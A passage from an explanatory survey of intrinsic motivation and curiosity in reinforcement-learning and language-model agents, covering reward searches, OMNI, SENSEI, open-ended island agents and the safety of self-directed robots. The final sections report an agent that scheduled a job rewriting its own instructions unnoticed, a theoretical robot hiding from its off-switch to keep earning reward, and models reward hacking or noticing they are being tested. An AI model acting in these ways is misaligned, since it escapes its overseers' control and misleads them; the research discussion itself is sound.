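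where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. An action it took two steps ago earns 0.5 × w₂, while one it last took 50 steps ago earns 0.98 × w₂. Unlike a count-based bonus, this reward recovers if the bird stays away for long enough.

Singh and colleagues searched for the best weights and averaged the results over 200 environments, with 10,000 steps in each life.

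| Reward | w₁ (eating) | w₂ (exploring) | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. It planned with a world model that made predictions from the current observation alone. After the bird found a worm in one place, the model predicted more worms there. But the next worm was always in a different corridor and stayed there until the bird ate it, so a bird that waited where it had last eaten would wait forever. The reward for exploring kept the bird moving from corridor to corridor even though its world model was still wrong.

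The search scored reward functions only by how many worms the birds ate. It still favoured one that gave a reward of up to 0.989 for exploring and only 0.147 for eating, because birds with that function ate more. A taste for exploring can evolve in the same way, without being selected for directly.

This depends on the agent having some limitation. With enough time and an accurate model of its world, a bird rewarded only for eating could learn the best way to eat. The 2010 experiments gave one agent too short a life to learn this and the other a faulty model. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis conclude more generally that designers should choose an agent's rewards by how well they serve the designers' own goals, and that the rewards need not match those goals.

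A shaping bonus could not serve this purpose, because it leaves the best policy unchanged and its effect fades with learning. In the box experiment, the agent had to stay interested in opening boxes for 10,000 steps before opening them brought any food. In the worm experiment, the bird needed a permanently different policy.

The results also complicate the common advice that a reward should specify what a robot should achieve, not how. Singh and colleagues still think this advice is sensible for people who write rewards by hand, since agents often learn to collect rewards for intermediate steps without finishing the task. Their own reward functions rewarded intermediate steps successfully, but finding them took an extensive search.

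The evolutionary account also depends on built-in choices. Singh and colleagues let the reward depend on the state of the boxes to make a reward for playing with them possible. In the second experiment, they included the time since an action because they expected exploration to help. The search could have given exploration no weight, so the large weight it did give is a finding. But the search could not have found a reward based on anything the researchers had left out.

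### Where this leaves intrinsic reward

The bird's learning algorithm adds the rewards for eating and exploring into one number, without marking one as extrinsic and the other as intrinsic. The two activities differ only in how directly they contribute to fitness, a continuum Barto described in 2012. Singh and colleagues point out that even sex only makes an animal's genes more likely to survive. Childhood play does too, but less directly and with less certainty.

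Their framework also suggests why typical intrinsic rewards depend on things inside the agent, such as memories and predictions. An animal takes much the same body and brain into different environments. A reward for doing what it has not done lately can therefore help in many of them, whereas a reward for seeking out one kind of box is useless where there are no such boxes.

We can still classify rewards by their purpose, but only after we decide which outcomes count as success. The researchers measured the bird's success by counting worms.

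### Asking a language model what is interesting

A search over reward functions has to run many simulated lives for each candidate, which becomes impractical in a complicated world. A language model offers a shortcut because it is trained on text in which people have described much of what they find worth doing.

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) used a language model to solve a problem with rewarding agents for learning progress alone. An agent in a kitchen could keep getting better at arranging cutlery in slightly different patterns without ever learning to cook, because every new pattern offers more progress. In *OMNI*, the agent first estimates its learning progress on each task. A language model is then given the tasks the agent already does well and classifies the others as interesting or boring. The program multiplies each boring task's share of practice by 0.001.

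Zhang and colleagues tested this in a version of Crafter with 15 tasks they considered interesting, such as making a pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks, which repeated the interesting ones with different numbers ("collect 6 wood"), and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. They also used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 kinds of instruction. In the table, a task counts as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time, and each figure is the median of ten runs.

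| How the agent chose what to practise | All Crafter tasks learned | Interesting Crafter tasks learned | BabyAI tasks learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| Learning progress and the language model's judgement | 82 | 14 | 8 |

The language model's judgement helped in both worlds, and the agent that used it did almost as well as one that used an ideal judge the researchers had built. But the Crafter test mostly measured whether the model could spot repetition, because Zhang and colleagues had made the boring tasks by changing numbers and, in further tests, by joining two tasks together or rewording them. It is much harder to judge which of two quite different activities is more worthwhile.

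In a third test, GPT-4 proposed new tasks for an agent in a simulated kitchen. The agent learned 13 of them, while an agent that followed learning progress over random tasks learned two. This is weaker evidence about interest, because many of the random tasks were too hard to learn and Zhang and colleagues had asked GPT-4 for tasks that were learnable as well as interesting.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) had a language model write the environment as well. The model described a task for a simulated robot, then wrote the code for the world, the reward and a test of success. A second check compared each task with similar earlier ones and discarded it if it was not interestingly new. The researchers supplied three starting tasks, none with moving objects, and the system then produced moving platforms, levers and obstacles.

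When Faldor and colleagues removed the second check and the request for interesting tasks, the tasks became less varied. This suggests that the judgement of interest contributed something, but the evidence comes from only three runs of each version, all of which treated every task as learnable. A second comparison included learning, and counted the tasks that the robot had learned and that a language model classified as interesting. The full system did better on this measure too, but it had an advantage because it had already used a language model to reject uninteresting tasks.

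### Pictures of an open drawer

Both systems need tasks described in words, whereas *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) starts from images. The paper describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which an agent cannot know that opening a drawer is interesting until it has opened one, and a novelty bonus may first lead it to hit the desk at different speeds.

Their solution has three steps. An agent explores using disagreement between its models as its only reward, and the program stores what it sees. GPT-4 then looks at pairs of these images and picks the more interesting of each pair. A smaller network learns to give higher scores to the images that GPT-4 preferred. When a new agent explores, it receives

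intrinsic reward = predicted interest + β × disagreement

The program uses a low β while the agent is somewhere dull, so the agent heads for something interesting, such as a key. Once predicted interest passes a threshold, β rises and the agent tries actions whose results it cannot yet predict, such as picking up the key.

The interest score peaked at events such as opening a drawer on a simulated desk. Agents with the combined reward interacted with useful objects more than agents rewarded for disagreement alone. But Sancaktar and colleagues set the threshold and both values of β by hand. GPT-4 also depended on what the first agent had done. It could choose a picture of an open drawer only if that agent had opened the drawer.

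A person can also state the preference directly. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) describes FoG, a method in which someone writes what the agent should do or avoid, and a language model turns this into code that adjusts the reward for discovering skills. A simulated cheetah trained this way learned not to roll over, while one trained with an ordinary skill-discovery method flipped often. The language model only has to work out how to detect tipping from the numbers in the cheetah's state.

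### Whose idea of interesting?

These methods assume that language models share people's sense of what is interesting. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mathematics problems based on school competitions. It compared 63 people's ratings of how interesting the problems were, on a scale from 0 to 100, with those of 12 language models.

The models' average ratings explained between 48% and 78% of the variation in the average human ratings. When the researchers split the people into two groups, one group's average ratings explained 72% of the variation in the other's. By this measure, the best models predicted average human ratings about as well as other people did.

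The models were worse at reproducing the differences between people. Mishra and colleagues calculated how far ratings would have to move, on average, for one set to match another. Two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart, while 11 of the 12 models were between 15.6 and 21.9 points from the human ratings. Combining four models reduced the distance to 9.1, so a system that consults several models might be less narrow than one that relies on just one.

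The models' ratings of interest also closely tracked their ratings of difficulty. For the reasoning models, one rating explained at least 90% of the variation in the other, compared with an average of 47% for individual people. An agent that relied on such a model to judge what is interesting might neglect easy activities that people enjoy.

On problems based on human ones, correlations with people's ratings ranged from about 0.69 to 0.88. On problems written by language models, even the best judge's ratings correlated at only 0.34, which was not statistically significant. The second result matters most for *OMNI-EPIC*, where language models both write and judge the tasks, so good agreement on human material may not carry over. However, Mishra and colleagues tested only mathematics and models from 2025 or earlier.

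Studies of pictures are likely to give a favourable impression of models for another reason. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) compares GPT-4o's judgements with people's, but deliberately focuses on images that people largely agree about. A model can learn that shared taste without learning how interests differ from person to person.

### A longer list that nobody wrote

Language models loosen the limits that designers impose. Unlike a program with two salient events, *OMNI-EPIC* can propose more tasks than a designer could ever list, and nobody had to specify that levers and moving platforms were worth trying.

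But the language model's preferences are no less built in for the agent. The agent did not learn them from its own experience, and it cannot revise them when a supposedly dull activity teaches it a lot. They come from human text and any further training by the model's developer. Faldor and colleagues could not rule out that their system was recreating environments from its training data, although they searched online and found no matches. They expect that a growing archive of discoveries could take the system beyond what people have thought of, but they have not shown this.

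Designers still make many of the older choices. Zhang and colleagues wrote a prompt asking the model to help the agent learn "as many interestingly different skills as possible". Faldor and colleagues chose the starting tasks and a simulator that restricts what the robot can encounter. Sensors also matter as much as before, because an agent needs them to tell whether it has reached a goal. A language model shown the playroom might well suggest ringing the bell, but an agent that cannot detect sound could not tell whether it had succeeded.

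Natural selection favours a taste for exploring if animals with that taste do better, whereas people write about what interests them for many reasons, few of which concern what a wheeled robot should practise next. The optimal reward framework suggests a fair test of preferences drawn from human text. Researchers could treat the language model's judgement as one candidate reward among many and compare how well agents using each candidate do across a wide range of environments. The experiments in *OMNI* are a small start on this comparison.

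Anyone can read a short list, which is one advantage it has over a language model. We could delete one word from the playroom agent's list and work out that the agent would ignore the bell. Nobody can inspect GPT-4's preferences this way, so we will mostly find their gaps when an agent runs into them. Zhang and colleagues expect this, because an agent that tries hard to satisfy any fixed measure of interest will tend to find cases where the measure is wrong. They suggest correcting the model regularly with new human judgements, which would make the people who give them another source of what the agent finds interesting.

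## What do language-model agents do when given no task?

In *OMNI* and similar systems, a language model judges what another agent should practise. A language model can also be the agent itself, sending commands to a simulated body and reading the results. Researchers have begun to run such agents without a task, and some of the agents do things that look a lot like play. They learn from these activities, but it is much harder to say why they do them.

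### Notes instead of rewards

A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text before it, called its context. It stores what it learned in training in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns context into new text. These normally stay fixed once people start using the model. Unlike the playroom agent's program, an ordinary language-model agent doesn't compute surprise or adjust action values while it acts.

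A language-model agent can still learn in two ways. Its observations stay in the context and affect what it does next, which researchers call in-context learning. The context has limited room, so the agent can also write notes to a file and read them later.

Designers can add an intrinsic reward to a language-model agent. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), a language model proposes tasks for a robot based on the objects in the scene and the robot's existing skills and past failures. A curiosity reward then favours tasks that are new but not too hard. The agents in the studies below had no such reward.

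Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each, telling them that they had no task and could do what they wanted. The agents could only store notes and send messages to a human operator, and each run lasted ten cycles. The agents took up projects in seven runs, experimented on their own thinking in four, and reflected philosophically on their own nature in seven. OpenAI's models took up projects in all six of their runs, while Claude Opus reflected on its own nature in all three. One agent designed a new version of an algorithm based on ant colonies and wrote a simulation it could not run.

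Szeider thinks these patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design, not self-awareness. The setting may also have encouraged introspection, since the agents had no world to explore.

### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a body on a simulated island. Each agent could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects. It received the position, size and colour of every object as text. The island had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and raised platforms, the tallest called the Spire. Throwing the rock hard enough produced extra cubes, but the instructions did not mention this.

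The main experiment had 13 agents, all using Claude Opus 4.7 in the coding assistant Claude Code. Each ran for 30 hours from the same starting point. Every hour, the program cleared the agent's context and reset the island, but kept the agent's files, including one for past events and one for knowledge and techniques.

Each session opened with the word "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, it automatically received the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." A file called SOUL.md also described the agent as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring.

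The 13 agents spent their time differently. Eight climbed the Spire, the earliest in its second hour and the latest in its thirtieth. Four built towers at least ten blocks high. Agent 9 spelled its name in cubes, used the ring as a basketball hoop and bowled the rock at a triangle of blocks. Agent 12 spent most of its time laying out figures on the ground, such as a butterfly and a sailboat, and checked its notes for shapes it had not yet made. Some agents rested, answering the automatic message with a single dot.

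Agent 1 placed eight cubes around a monument it had built and hopped from one to the next under a rule that it must not touch the ground. This rule is much like the child's rule about dark tiles, which IMAGINE could not handle. A language-model agent can write the rule as a sentence and check whether its recorded moves followed it.

Agent 10 appeared to juggle two blocks for 50 cycles, but then noticed that all 50 had taken only 2.4 seconds, while a single throw needed about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. It realized that it had mostly been grabbing the blocks again just after releasing them, so it cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. It had already built a monument to an earlier success that probably had the same flaw.

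Cloos and colleagues looked for four signs of play: self-imposed rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals that the agent readily changes or drops. They had a language model rate the transcripts for these signs. Over ten hours, agents using Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as those using the smaller Haiku 4.5. The scores are sums over episodes, so they partly measure how much an agent did. They don't measure enjoyment, and the researchers leave open whether the agents enjoyed anything.

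### What the agents learned

Cloos and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything useful by giving them four tasks that nobody had mentioned during the 30 hours. They compared the agents with 13 others that used the same model but had empty memory files. Each agent had one hour per task.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
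| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, so to build a third, an agent must know that the rock can produce more cubes. One inexperienced agent discovered this during the test when, after building two towers and declaring the task complete, it went exploring, moved the rock and noticed an extra cube.

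Both groups had the same weights, so any difference had to come from the files. Cloos and colleagues confirmed this by deleting specific knowledge and testing the agent five times on each task. Without its notes on the rock, Agent 2 built two towers instead of about six, but its results on the other tasks did not change significantly.

Agent 1 had learned to throw blocks in the middle of a jump, which sends them much higher because they keep the jump's speed. Without those notes, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to get a block onto the Spire. But it put more objects there when that was the task, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which was more reliable. Six agents had discovered the mid-jump throw, although the researchers did not know their simulator allowed it. A language model had added the rule when it wrote the island's code.

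These deletions are good evidence that the notes stored particular skills, although the researchers edited the memories of only three agents. The comparison with inexperienced agents shows that 30 hours on the island helped. Testing whether play was a better use of that time would need a third group that spent 30 hours on, for example, assigned building tasks.

The notes also preserved mistakes. Agent 7 had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It built significantly taller towers after the researchers deleted this note. Agent 12 recorded as "verified" that a jump raised its body by only about two centimetres, and told itself not to waste time climbing. It never stood on a raised platform during its 30 hours or in the tests.

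An intrinsic reward might have helped here. The CURIOUS agent reserves some practice for every goal, so it would have kept trying to jump. Agent 12 had no such mechanism, only a note that jumping was not worth trying. Agent 9 did correct a false note that the rock could not be placed, but only after it happened to try again at a different height.

### Without the curious description

An agent that explores after reading that it is curious may just be following instructions. Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more agents with Opus 4.7, without SOUL.md. They also cut their own additions to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to little more than where to find the files and how to reach the island. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

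The full description was not enough by itself, either. Five agents using GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6 had it but did far less. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, no Kimi agent reported laying out a pattern, and only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time on their files or resting. Each model ran in a different coding assistant with its own standard instructions, so the models may not explain the whole difference.

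Five runs are too few to reliably detect a moderate effect of the description, and the agents still received other prompts. The automatic message still included an instruction not to stop, and the template for the knowledge file suggested labelling entries as verified, mistakes or hypotheses and noting what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. An agent that forms and tests a hypothesis is therefore partly following instructions for keeping notes.

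Cloos and colleagues also introduced hourly resets because agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. In some early runs, before the researchers isolated the agents from other files on the computer, agents inferred that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing. This inference may lead a model to behave as it predicts the researchers expect.

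### Six potions

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared models directly with people. They used existing data from 175 people who had played a game about brewing potions. On each turn, the player chose one of six potions, then picked two or four ingredients in order and saw whether the recipe was right. After some practice, players had 144 turns on which they could choose any potion, followed by a surprise test on all six. They were offered nothing extra for learning the recipes.

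The researchers turned the game into text and ran it 50 times with each of five models. One of these, Centaur, had been trained on data from psychology experiments to predict human behaviour. The last column below gives the entropy of the player's choices. It is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and ln 6 (about 1.79) for one who picks all six equally often.

| Player | Correct during free choice | Correct in the test | Chose the same potion as last time | Variety of choices |
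|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe that worked and kept using it. Its median test score was 17%, which is the score for knowing one of the six recipes and getting the rest wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept choosing one potion, but usually without finding the recipe. In all 50 runs, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list. People tended to learn the recipes gradually and then rehearse them in turn. Gemini came closest to this, but its 50 runs varied much less than the 175 people did.

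The instructions only described a game in which you create potions, so repeating a successful recipe was a reasonable way to follow them. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means collecting positive feedback in a way that misses the point. The more interesting finding is that people explored even though they weren't told to.

The result was fairly robust. When GPT-5 was asked to reason step by step, its success rate rose to 99%, but it still repeated its previous choice 98% of the time. Telling models to act like a student in a psychology study or replacing the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words made little difference. The main exception was Claude, which got 45% right with the acrobatic moves, but it also kept choosing the same one. On a website matching the one people had used, GPT-5.4 repeated its choices 84% of the time, often without success.

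In a second game, players filled fishing nets with one kind of animal at a time and lost their progress if they switched. People tend to stick with their choice for too long. Gemini and Qwen were about as persistent as people, and GPT-5 was more persistent. Claude switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, once in each. Centaur gave up too easily. Newer models may choose differently in both games.

Cloos and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on their island for ten hours and found all four signs of play, though fewer instances than with Opus 4.7. A general drive towards novelty or progress should have affected its choice of potions too. However, the island was a much richer environment, and the agents there had the curious description and a message telling them to do whatever they wanted. It would be easy to test how much the description and message matter by adding them to the potion game.

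### Surprises in the middle of a task

Models given a task often ignore surprising things, even when these would help. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions where agents would come across them, such as in a file called solution.sh, and recorded how often agents saw that a solution existed and how often they then opened or used it.

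| Type of task | Saw that the solution existed | Opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Work in a computer terminal | 79–81% of runs | 37–50% |
| Fixing faults in software | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Everyday tasks in simulated apps | Over 90% | At most 6.3% |

The ranges cover three models. More reasoning raised one model's use of the planted solutions in the terminal tasks from 11% to 37%. Removing a special file-editing tool roughly doubled the rate at which agents investigated what they had found. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with the tool go straight into a practised routine instead of looking around. Prompts that told agents to explore also improved their results on the ordinary tasks, which had no planted solutions.

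A model might leave such a file alone because using it looks like cheating. But if that were the main reason, more reasoning would probably make it use the file less often, not more. A useful planted clue that doesn't give away the answer would be a better test of curiosity.

### Can a model with fixed weights be curious?

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, co-authored by Schmidhuber, argues that current language-model agents explore but are not curious. It takes four features of curiosity from earlier research and adds the requirement that what the agent learns must outlast its context. Open-ended curiosity also requires the agent to choose what to investigate.

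By the paper's definition, a curious agent studying a new material would predict how each possible experiment might turn out under competing explanations, then run the one that would best distinguish between those explanations. An agent that only generated many varied ideas, tested them in any order and recorded the results would not count as curious.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* rejects two well-known designs by this standard. Voyager, which plays *Minecraft*, stores programs for skills it has learned, and Reflexion writes down lessons from its failures. But neither has a component that scores its predictions about the environment, so neither can choose actions to improve those predictions.

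The paper accepts the defense that in-context learning already improves a language model's predictions, but objects that the agent does not choose actions to produce that improvement, and that the improvement disappears with the context. The second objection is weaker for agents that keep notes, since the island agents used theirs for 30 hours. Fixed weights are not a decisive obstacle either, since the paper's own example of success, WorldLLM, does not change the language model's weights. WorldLLM instead updates written hypotheses about its environment and chooses actions according to how badly those hypotheses predict what happens.

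Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, studied whether in-context learning could supply a reward for curiosity. Their predictor is a network with fixed weights that reads a history of actions and observations and predicts the next observation. A separate policy learns to choose actions that earn an intrinsic reward calculated from those predictions. One version of the reward measures how much an observation helps the predictor with everything that comes later:

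intrinsic reward = sum over later observations of [ln p(with this observation in the history) − ln p(with it hidden)]

Ideally, this reward would equal the information gained about how the world works. But the agent can also earn it by finding out where it is. Suppose a robot knows a house perfectly, but its wheels slip, so it ends up in the kitchen or the hall with equal probability and then stays there for a step. The predictor assigns the next view a probability of 1 when its input includes the observation showing which room the robot is in, and 0.5 when that observation is hidden. The robot therefore receives a reward of ln 1 − ln 0.5, or about 0.69, every time this happens, although it has learned nothing new about the house.

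Elmoznino and colleagues prove that this kind of problem is unavoidable in general. If outcomes are partly random and depend on the current state, no reward calculated from a finite number of such predictions will match information gain in every environment, though an approximate reward may still work well in a particular environment.

The problem disappears when the result of an action does not depend on the current state, as in a series of separate experiments. The reward above then approaches information gain as the series gets longer, and a second reward, for learning progress on the latest observation, can also be calculated. Elmoznino and colleagues tested both in three environments, including the code-breaking game Mastermind. In ordinary Mastermind, rewarding surprise worked about as well as the new rewards. In a noisy version, where guesses containing one of the colours produced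 unreliable feedback, the policy that sought surprise did worse than random guessing, while the other two still did well.

These were small networks trained for the purpose, and a general language model's predictions may be less well calibrated. The island is the harder kind of environment, because moving a block changes what the agent can do next. But once trained, a policy of this sort can explore a new environment without computing any reward. The agents on the island could therefore still have been curious without an intrinsic reward, since their weights might already have contained a tendency to seek out what they could learn.

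### Motivation, imitation or obedience

Obedience explains why the agents kept going, since a message told them to continue whenever they stopped. It explains their choice of activities less well, because Opus 4.7 did much the same range of things without the description, and GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 did much less even with it.

Many of those choices look like imitation. Bowling, basketball, constellations and a heart in memory of a lost ring all come from human culture, which the models learned about from text. Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples cannot fully explain the behaviour, because the island was new and the agents learned things there that helped them later. The agents were therefore probably not just replaying stored sequences, but a model could also make real discoveries by imitating how a curious person behaves in a strange place.

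Intrinsic motivation is the least tested of the three. These agents did not have it if it requires a reward that the agent computes as it acts, but they might have had it if it means a trained tendency to choose activities they can still learn from. Training may have favoured such a tendency because exploring helps models complete tasks, just as the search in the worm experiment favoured exploring because it led to food. But nobody has shown that the island agents chose their activities this way. At present, the most likely explanation is that they imitated human play and the prompts kept them at it.

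An experiment could separate the explanations by giving an agent several things to do that differ in how much it can learn from them. Two devices would have invented names. One would follow a hidden rule that the agent could work out, and the other would respond at random. The third option would be a set of bowling pins, which the agent already understood completely. Some agents would get no description of themselves and a message that they were free to stop. Others would be told that they liked a fixed routine.

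| Explanation | What the agent does most | With no description and permission to stop | With a description that favours routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation to learn | Studies the learnable device until it has mastered it | Keeps going while there is more to learn | Still studies the device |
| Imitation of human play | Plays familiar games such as bowling | Still plays them for a while | Acts like someone with a routine |
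| Obedience | Whatever the prompt suggests | Stops | Follows the routine |

The researchers could then delete the agent's notes on the device it had mastered. An agent motivated by learning should return to the device, work out the rule again and lose interest a second time. The similar deletions on the island tested the agent's abilities rather than its choices.

A model that imitated a curious person closely enough would pass these tests too. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* proposes a stricter test, in which researchers remove the signal behind an agent's preference for informative actions and check that the preference disappears. In WorldLLM, that signal is a separate part of the program and is easy to switch off. In a language model, researchers would first have to find activity inside the network that tracks how much the agent expects to learn, then suppress it and see whether the agent's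 choices change.

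## Can people direct an agent that sets its own goals?

A household robot that played as freely as the agents on the island would be playing among other people's belongings. Its owner would want some idea of which goals it will choose and some way to keep it away from certain things.

The designer of a robot that sets its own goals chooses its reward rule, sensors and goal space, but not what it will encounter. One robot may learn to strike piano keys, while an identical robot in another home learns to turn on the gas. Nobody could predict from the program alone which of these a robot would learn. The designer has never seen most of the homes where the robot will work, so to direct it, people have to favour some goals and rule out others without listing them all.

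The usual measure of success for these robots leaves out much of this problem. Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, give it as a formula that amounts to this:

score = average performance over all the tasks someone might later set in that environment

The robot first explores alone, and only its later performance counts toward its score. Breaking a dozen plates while learning to stack them would not lower that score. The score is also an average over every possible task, including the many that no user will ever want.

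### What could go wrong

The mildest problem is wasted practice. Suppose the owner wants a robot to put toys away and leaves it alone for 100 hours in a room with 5 toys and 45 other movable objects. If the robot finds everything equally interesting, it spends 10 hours on the toys and 90 on cushions, cables and shoes. Cartoni and colleagues say the robot usually ends up with shallow knowledge of everything it has discovered.

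Exploration can also do harm while it is happening. Suppose a guest leaves a handbag on a chair. The robot can predict the chair almost perfectly, but it considers 100 different objects equally likely to come out of the bag. Under a reward for surprise, taking one out earns ln 100, or about 4.6, while looking at the chair earns close to 0, so the robot searches the bag. A reward for information gain would also lead it to search the bag, at least until it had learned what guests usually carry. The guest has good reason to object even though the learning algorithm has worked correctly.

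Goals can change as learning continues, even if the reward rule stays the same. Once a robot has mastered drawers, they are no longer surprising, and it may move on to the medicine cabinet. Some language-model agents can also change their own instructions. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that OpenClaw, an agent that acts on a user's behalf, scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own SOUL.md file. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

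Lastly, an agent may pursue resources or control because they help with almost anything else. The playroom agent turned on the light as a step towards music, which was harmless. A more capable robot might avoid being switched off for a similar reason. If it expects a reward of 1 a day from learning, with a discount factor of 0.99 per day, staying on is worth 100 and being off for good is worth 0. It would then get more reward by hiding from the person with the switch. If the reward fades, a robot with nothing left to learn loses little by being off, but it also has a strong reason to get through a locked door into a room it has never seen. A reward for empowerment makes control valuable in itself.

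This last risk rests on theory more than observation. The playroom agent had no way to represent being off, let alone to prevent it.

### Trying everything

Much of the mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can always get from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) asked what happens without this assumption.

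Their result concerns asymptotically optimal agents, meaning that in every environment a computer could simulate, their expected future reward eventually approaches the best they could get from their current position. This is a fairly weak requirement, because an agent stuck in a pit meets it by doing as well as is possible from inside the pit.

Cohen and colleagues prove that for any event, such an agent will, with probability 1, either cause it or lose the recurring opportunity to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself. The theorem also applies to other events, such as burning down the house.

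The proof depends on the agent having to keep trying everything. Suppose it has pressed a red button 20 times with no benefit. It must be prepared for an environment that matches the real one so far, but where the 21st press brings the maximum reward forever. An agent that never pressed the button again would permanently miss out in that environment, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies after the 21st press, and to any other course of action the agent keeps having the chance to take. If each press has a 1% chance of starting a fire, the chance of no fire is 37% after 100 presses and about 0.004% after 1,000.

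The theorem assumes that nothing the agent can do in the real environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. An agent that found such reward could safely stop exploring. The dangerous opportunity must also keep coming up in situations the agent could recognise, with a chance of harm that does not shrink towards zero. The theorem sets no time limit, so the accident might come after a minute or a million years.

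None of the curious agents in the earlier experiments has this guarantee of optimality, so the theorem does not imply that they will destroy themselves. An agent whose novelty bonus fades, for example, may stop pressing the red button after a few tries. Under the theorem, though, no designer can guarantee both that an agent will eventually do as well as possible in every computable environment and that it will never cause an irreversible accident that remains within its reach.

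One option is to give up the first half of the promise. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent, which weighs every possible environment by its probability, choosing between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky action gives 0 until some unknown time, then switches to 1 permanently. At the start, the agent assigns a probability of 1/4 to the switch having already happened and 1/2 to it never happening. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the risky action once is worth 0.5875 per step on average, more than the safe action's 0.5, so the agent should try it. Suppose it instead tries at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the risky action will never give a reward is now 102/103, and another attempt is worth less than 0.46. The agent therefore has good reason to stop trying, even though the risky action may eventually give the higher reward.

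Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves its exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor pick its actions. They prove that in the long run Mentee earns at least as much reward as its mentor would and hands over control less and less. In a simple simulated world with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

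A mentor who acts can protect the agent from dangers that a mentor who only vetoes its plans would miss. A person may never carry out a long and dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet might not recognise the danger if the agent proposed it. But the agent then explores only what the mentor habitually does, which removes much of the reason for letting it choose its own goals.

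### Why give an agent this much freedom?

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argues for systems that keep discovering new things. It calls a system open-ended, from an observer's point of view, if its products are both novel and learnable. They are novel if an observer who stopped learning today would always meet products later that are harder to predict. They are learnable if seeing more of the system's history helps the observer predict what it produces next. A television showing random images is not open-ended, because once the observer has learned the odds, the images never become harder to predict.

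Their argument starts from the definition of superhuman intelligence as the ability to do a wide range of tasks better than any human. Such a system would almost certainly have to find solutions that people have not found. They argue that training on a fixed collection of human data is unlikely to be enough, because people seldom record how they made their discoveries, including the failed attempts. The system will have to produce its own experience, form hypotheses and test them. Setting its own goals is one way for it to produce that experience.

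However, the leading example Hughes and colleagues give, AlphaGo, does not choose its goals. Its designers gave the program, which beat the best human players at Go, one fixed aim: to win at Go. Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. Their argument therefore supports systems that make endless discoveries, but it doesn't show how many of those discoveries require an agent to choose its own goals. They would answer that AlphaGo was confined to one game and that a general system needs a much wider supply of problems, though people could supply some of these.

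Hughes and colleagues write that open-ended systems often have no clear objective that a person could adjust, and that they are "increasingly unpredictable by design". They say nobody has yet solved the problem of steering such a system towards an objective without ending its open-endedness. They regard safety as a minimum requirement, without which nobody should try to build a powerful system.

They also argue that a system would stop being open-ended for people who cannot understand it, because it would no longer be learnable. This offers limited reassurance, since learnability requires only that predictions improve with experience. If an owner's guesses about a robot improved from 20% correct to 30%, the robot would meet that definition, but the guesses would be little help in protecting the medicine cabinet.

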